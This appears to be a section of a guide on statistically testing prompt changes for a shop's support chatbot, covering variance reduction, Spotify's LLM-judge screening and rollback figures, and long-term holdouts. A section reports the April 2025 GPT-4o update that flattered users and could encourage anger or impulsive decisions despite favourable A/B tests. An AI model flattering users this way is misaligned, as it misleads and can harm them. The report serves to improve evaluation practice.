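Offline methods can also reduce the number of customers an A/B test needs. Many teams use each customer's earlier behaviour to explain some of the variation in the outcome. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, says one such method, CUPED, can cut the required sample by about half. CUPED would help the shop less, because many customers who ask about a parcel have never written before.

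Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, uses the similarity of the two policies instead. If A and B would do the same thing for a customer, her outcome adds noise to the comparison but no information about which is better. An ordinary A/B test nevertheless counts her as much as anyone else. Jeunen weights each record by

w = (b − a) / (pb + (1 − p)a),

where a and b are the probabilities that prompts A and B would take the logged action, and p is the share of customers assigned to B. The weight is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

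Suppose the only difference between the prompts is that A looks up the order in 30% of chats and B in 70%. With an even split, a chat with a lookup gets a weight of (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5 = +0.8, and a chat without one gets −0.8, whichever prompt produced it. In an ordinary test, B's chats get +2 and A's get −2. Since variance depends on the squared weights, it falls to about 0.64/4 = 16% of the ordinary test's variance, and the shop could detect a one-point change with about 2,300 customers per arm instead of 14,400.

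This saving depends on the lookup being the only difference. If B also words its replies differently, the method will treat A's lookups and B's lookups as equivalent and miss the effect of the wording. The shop could avoid this by treating the whole reply as the action, but the two prompts will rarely have similar probabilities of producing the same long reply. With almost no overlap, the estimate would be about as precise as one from an ordinary A/B test. Jeunen proves that the variance is never higher than in an ordinary test, but the proof requires correct probabilities, which are hard to get for free text. The method therefore suits changes to discrete choices, such as which tool to call or when to transfer a customer.

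All of Jeunen's evidence comes from simulations. In one, the current policy nearly always chose a single safe action, while the new one spread half of its choices over 100 actions. The most precise design gave the new policy about 81% of the traffic and had 18% less variance than an even split. But a team worried about harm would want to give an exploratory policy very little traffic.

Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, also use methods from offline evaluation. They compare the two algorithms in steps, through a hypothetical algorithm midway between them. The errors in the two estimates then tend to rise and fall together, so more of the error cancels when the team subtracts one estimate from the other.

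### Spotify's filter

Spotify uses LLM judges offline to discard weak candidates, then runs A/B tests to measure how users respond to the rest (*Better Experiments with LLM Evals*). Only about 12% of its A/B tests end in a shipped improvement, so better screening could save a lot of traffic.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 12 of 100 ideas would improve the product, and the judge passes 80% of the good ideas and 40% of the others. The company would run about 45 tests instead of 100, and the share that succeed would rise from 12% to 21%. It would also reject two or three good ideas without ever knowing. Spotify doesn't report how much its judges have raised the success rate.

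Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports the 12% figure for the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. Many of those experiments test infrastructure changes that nobody expects to improve the user's experience, and a restart after a bug counts as a new experiment. About 64% of tests produce what Spotify calls learning: a gain, a detected regression, or a neutral result from a test large enough to have found the effect.

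Spotify also reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, such as crash rates or session length, and that offline evaluation had flagged none of these problems. But Rydberg describes the same 42% as including changes that merely failed to improve their target. This makes the figure weaker evidence for A/B tests, because the share of changes with harm that only a live test could reveal may be much lower.

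Spotify recommends running the judges on each A/B test's data after the test ends, to see whether users did better with the version the judge preferred. This is a good way to find a judge's faults, but using the results to build a ship, drop or test rule is risky. If the judge scores the same sessions that supply the online result, a sample that happens to include more easy customers raises both the judge's score and the online result. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in these two measurements raised the estimated squared correlation from about 0.6 to 0.86 and nearly doubled the rate of mistaken releases. The team should calculate the offline effect from separate conversations.

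The filter also distorts the record, because only candidates that passed it have online results. Their offline scores vary less than those of all candidates, so subtracting the usual amount of noise can remove nearly all the remaining variation. Schultzberg gives a case where a true squared correlation of 0.6 then appears to be 1. He corrects for this with a statistical model of the filter, which is possible only if the team recorded what the filter was.

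Even a large offline gain may produce an online effect too small for most teams to detect. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that screens ranking models for job-search alerts offline and then A/B tests those that pass. In two rounds, a standard measure of ranking quality rose by about 8%, while daily active users rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. For an outcome with a 10% base rate, detecting a relative change of 0.12% would take 100 million users per arm. The shop could never confirm such a gain, so it would have to rely on an outcome that the change affects more directly, such as whether the customer got the right delivery date.

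### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A clear A/B test result can also lead to the wrong decision. The GPT-4o update that flattered users had done well in both offline evaluations and a small A/B test, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, its internal hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

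OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that launching had been the wrong decision.

A larger test with the same metrics would probably not have helped. If users did like the flattering answers, a larger sample would only have measured that preference more precisely. A short test also mainly measures how people react to an answer, whereas the harm from encouraging someone's anger or an impulsive decision may come weeks later and outside the chat. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release checks.

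Rare harms are just as easy to miss. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 people, but a test that gave the update to 10,000 users would include only one of them on average. OpenAI has not published the size or length of its test, so it is hard to say whether the data could have revealed the problem.

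The update also combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. A team that has approved three prompt edits separately should therefore also evaluate the final prompt with all three included.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release evaluations and committing to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also considered an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These measures give more weight to expert doubts, and replay could help check those doubts. If one of the shop's staff feels that B agrees too quickly with angry customers, the team can write a grader for that fault and compare how often A and B commit it on the same prefixes.

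Slow effects require a different check. Rydberg reports that some changes at Spotify increase engagement while they are new, but users return to their old habits within weeks. The shop could keep 5% of customers on prompt A for three months after releasing B. With 30,000 customers over that time, it could reliably detect a difference of about 2.2 percentage points in the share who write again. That difference would include any harm that built up too slowly for the first test to detect.
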